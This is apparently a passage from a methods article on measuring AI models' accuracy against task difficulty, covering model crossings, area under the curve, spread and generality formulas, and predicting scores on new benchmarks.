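| Bin | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 94.3% | 92.3% | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 83.7% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
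| 4 | 84.6% | 82.1% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 68.9% | 66.9% | 79.0% | 70.1% |
| 6 | 53.7% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 70.4% |
| 7 | 50.4% | 48.0% | 45.5% | 59.1% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 40.3% | 32.0% | 53.5% |
| 9 | 36.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% | 43.5% |

Qwen2.5-14B did better overall than the 32-billion-parameter version. Zhang and colleagues say that it consistently outperformed the larger model in bins 5 to 8, but the larger model was slightly ahead in bin 6. The larger model was also ahead in bin 9, where both scored close to chance. Only the 11-point gap in bin 8 is large. The researchers ran the open models in a compressed 4-bit form, so the full versions might compare differently.

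The curves for Qwen3-14B and GPT-4.1 Mini cross more convincingly. Qwen3-14B was 9 points ahead in bin 5, about level in bin 6, 14 points behind in bin 7 and 22 points behind in bin 8. The lead changes in the middle of the data, and the gap is then large in two neighbouring bins.

Small samples can produce crossings by chance. *PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on the N-Queens puzzle with boards from 4×4 to 12×12, and 12 of the 21 pairs of models changed order at some board size. For example, Gemma3-12B scored 97% on 5×5 boards and the slightly larger Qwen3-14B scored 93%, but Qwen3-14B did better on some other sizes.

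Each model attempted 200 puzzles with each prompt, or about 22 per board size, so a gap of 4 points amounts to less than one puzzle. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would change order at least once across the nine sizes about 98% of the time. Even if one model were truly 5 points better at every size, the order would still change almost 90% of the time. The count of 12 pairs is therefore weak evidence that the models have different strengths.

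The board-size curves mostly show how well models find a missing number in increasingly long lists, which is a simpler task than the puzzle's name suggests. Xu and colleagues gave the models boards with every queen but one already in place. Each column must hold exactly one queen, so the answer is always the empty column, and the model never needs to check a diagonal.

Comparing models on the same items makes a crossing easier to confirm. Items that both models solve or both fail don't affect the gap, so the evaluator can count only the items that exactly one model solved. If one model alone solved 15 items in a bin and the other alone solved 5, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. An evaluator who searches many pairs and bins for crossings needs stronger evidence or a second set of items.

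### The 50% point and the area under the curve

The 50% point is easy to interpret, but it leaves out the curve's slope, and METR has found that it can be unstable when few tasks are hard enough. Two models can also rank differently at 50% and at 80%. METR estimated a 50% point of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, and one of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. But Claude Opus 4.5 had the shorter 80% point, at 27 minutes against 32. Logistic curves through these values cross at about 46 minutes, where both models succeed 75% of the time.

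This crossing depends on giving each model its own slope. If an evaluator instead fits one shared slope, which METR later found predicts better, two logistic curves cannot cross, whatever the data.

A curve may also cross 50% more than once. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a small reasoning model whose accuracy rose between low and medium difficulty, from 47.5% to 50.9% on Bengali problems and from 4.5% to 35.7% on Swahili problems. The model had largely stopped using those languages on the medium problems, and the paper suggests that it solved more of them by switching to a language it handles better. If accuracy on Bengali problems falls below 50% again at high difficulty, the curve crosses 50% twice.

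The area under the curve uses all the points and doesn't require a formula. For a model that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond, the area equals that difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the area "capability". Unlike an average score, it doesn't depend on how many items the benchmark has at each difficulty.

The area under the curve depends on the units of the horizontal axis. Suppose one model solves every Tower of Hanoi puzzle up to 6 disks and nothing larger, while another solves half of all attempts up to 10 disks. The areas are 6 and 5 if the axis counts disks, so the first model leads. They are 63 and about 512 if it counts moves, so the second leads by a factor of about eight. The area also keeps growing as the test gets longer if the model can guess, so two studies must use the same range for their areas to be comparable.

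Two models can have nearly equal areas under their curves but perform differently on the hardest problems. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026), o3-mini averaged 91.4% and a distilled DeepSeek model averaged 91.5% over four levels of complexity, but on the hardest level they scored 84.4% and 89.1%, respectively.

Some studies instead report the largest vertical gap between two curves. *XLGoBench* (2026) reports this gap between a model's curves in English and in another language, and calls it the signed max divergence. This measure identifies the worst case but depends heavily on the curves' slope. If switching languages has the same effect as making tasks 50% longer, the largest gap between two logistic curves is 10 percentage points with a slope of 1 and 38 with a slope of 4.

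### Spread and generality

Spread and its reciprocal, generality, show whether a model solves hard tasks while missing easier ones. For example, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested people and programs on letter series, which require continuing a pattern or filling a gap. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions had large areas under their curves but lower generality than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of that type but failed simple series of other types.

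The original 2021 formula is

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

where Ψ is the area under the curve ψ(h), and M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh. For a model that solves everything up to difficulty H, Ψ is H and M is H²/2, so the spread is zero for any H.

Dhar and colleagues instead use

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh, with h̄ = M/Ψ

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the model's successes. For the same step-shaped curve, h̄ is H/2 and S² is H³/12, so the spread grows with the model's ability.

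| Model solves everything up to | Spread, 2021 formula | Spread, 2025 formula | Generality, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.31 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0 | 6.53 | 0.15 |

Dividing S² by the area, as in an ordinary variance, would not fix this, because the spread would then be H/√12, which still grows with H.

The 2021 formula also works for gradual curves. Suppose a better model has the same curve moved k units to the right, with perfect accuracy on the first k units. Its area is larger by k. Both 2M and Ψ² increase by 2kΨ + k², and these increases cancel, so the spread stays the same.

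The measure's main weakness is that it can mislead when the test covers a limited range of difficulty. If a model has the same accuracy c at every difficulty up to the test's maximum, q, the spread is q × √(c(1 − c)). A model at 95% throughout has a spread of 0.22q, and one at 50% has a spread of 0.5q. The first looks more than twice as general, although difficulty affects neither model's accuracy.

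Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use a normalised generality, which is 1 for a step curve, 0 for a flat curve and −1 for the curve of a model that solves only the hardest tasks. Their printed formula takes the square root of a negative number for any curve more orderly than a flat one, so the analyst has to take the root of the absolute value and then restore the sign. They also recommend including some tasks that every model can solve and some that every model fails.

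Spread also discards the reason for the failures, so it can't separate a missing subject area from random errors.

### Predicting accuracy on a new set of tasks

An evaluator can predict a model's score on a new benchmark by averaging the model's accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by the share of new tasks that fall in it. The table describes two hypothetical sets of logic problems from the middle of Zhang and colleagues' range.

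| Bin | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks, set X | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Share of tasks, set Y | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

For Qwen3-14B on set X, the sum is 0.3 × 84.1 + 0.4 × 79.0 + 0.2 × 70.1 + 0.1 × 45.5, or 75%. The same calculation gives GPT-4.1 Mini 73%. On set Y, the predictions are 50% for Qwen3-14B and 61% for GPT-4.1 Mini, so the better choice depends on the set.

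These predictions need a margin of error. If each bin's accuracy came from 150 problems and set Y has 200, the 95% range for GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on Y is about 53% to 69% from sampling error alone. Most of that uncertainty comes from the size of set Y, so a more precise curve would narrow the range only slightly.

The prediction also depends on several conditions:

- The evaluator calculates complexity for the new tasks in exactly the same way.
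- The new tasks lie within the range of the old ones.
- Within each bin, the new tasks are of the same kind, in the same language and equally easy to guess.
- The model runs with the same prompt, tools and limits, and the scoring rules are the same.

The prompt can matter more than complexity. When Xu and colleagues replaced a minimal N-Queens prompt with one that listed the rules, told the model to check each candidate and included worked examples, average accuracy rose from 37.4% to 90.0%. A curve from the first prompt would not have predicted results with the second.

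The best check is to write down a prediction, run the model on the new set and compare the prediction with the result in each bin. If the total is right but the bins are wrong, the errors have cancelled and may not cancel next time. As a partial example, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on its revised task suite, and the new time horizons were generally within the earlier confidence intervals. This was an easy test, because the two suites share most of their tasks and the intervals are wide. The rubric-based predictors of Zhou and colleagues were less accurate on new benchmarks, which are a harder test.

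### What a published curve should report

Readers can check a curve, and reuse it for their own tasks, if its authors publish the following:

1. The complexity measure, how they calculated it, and evidence that models fail more often as it rises.
2. The number of tasks in each bin, the types of task there, and how many are close variants of one another.
3. The accuracy in each bin with its interval, shown next to any fitted curve.
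4. The formula for the fitted curve, including its slope, floor, ceiling and any penalty used in the fit.
5. The range of complexity tested, with any extrapolated part of the curve drawn differently.
6. The model version, prompt, tools, token limit, number of attempts and scoring rules.
7. Any rescaling of the axes, how many numbers the authors adjusted, and how well the curve predicted settings they had left out.
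8. The result of every attempt, so that others can compare models item by item or apply a different complexity measure.
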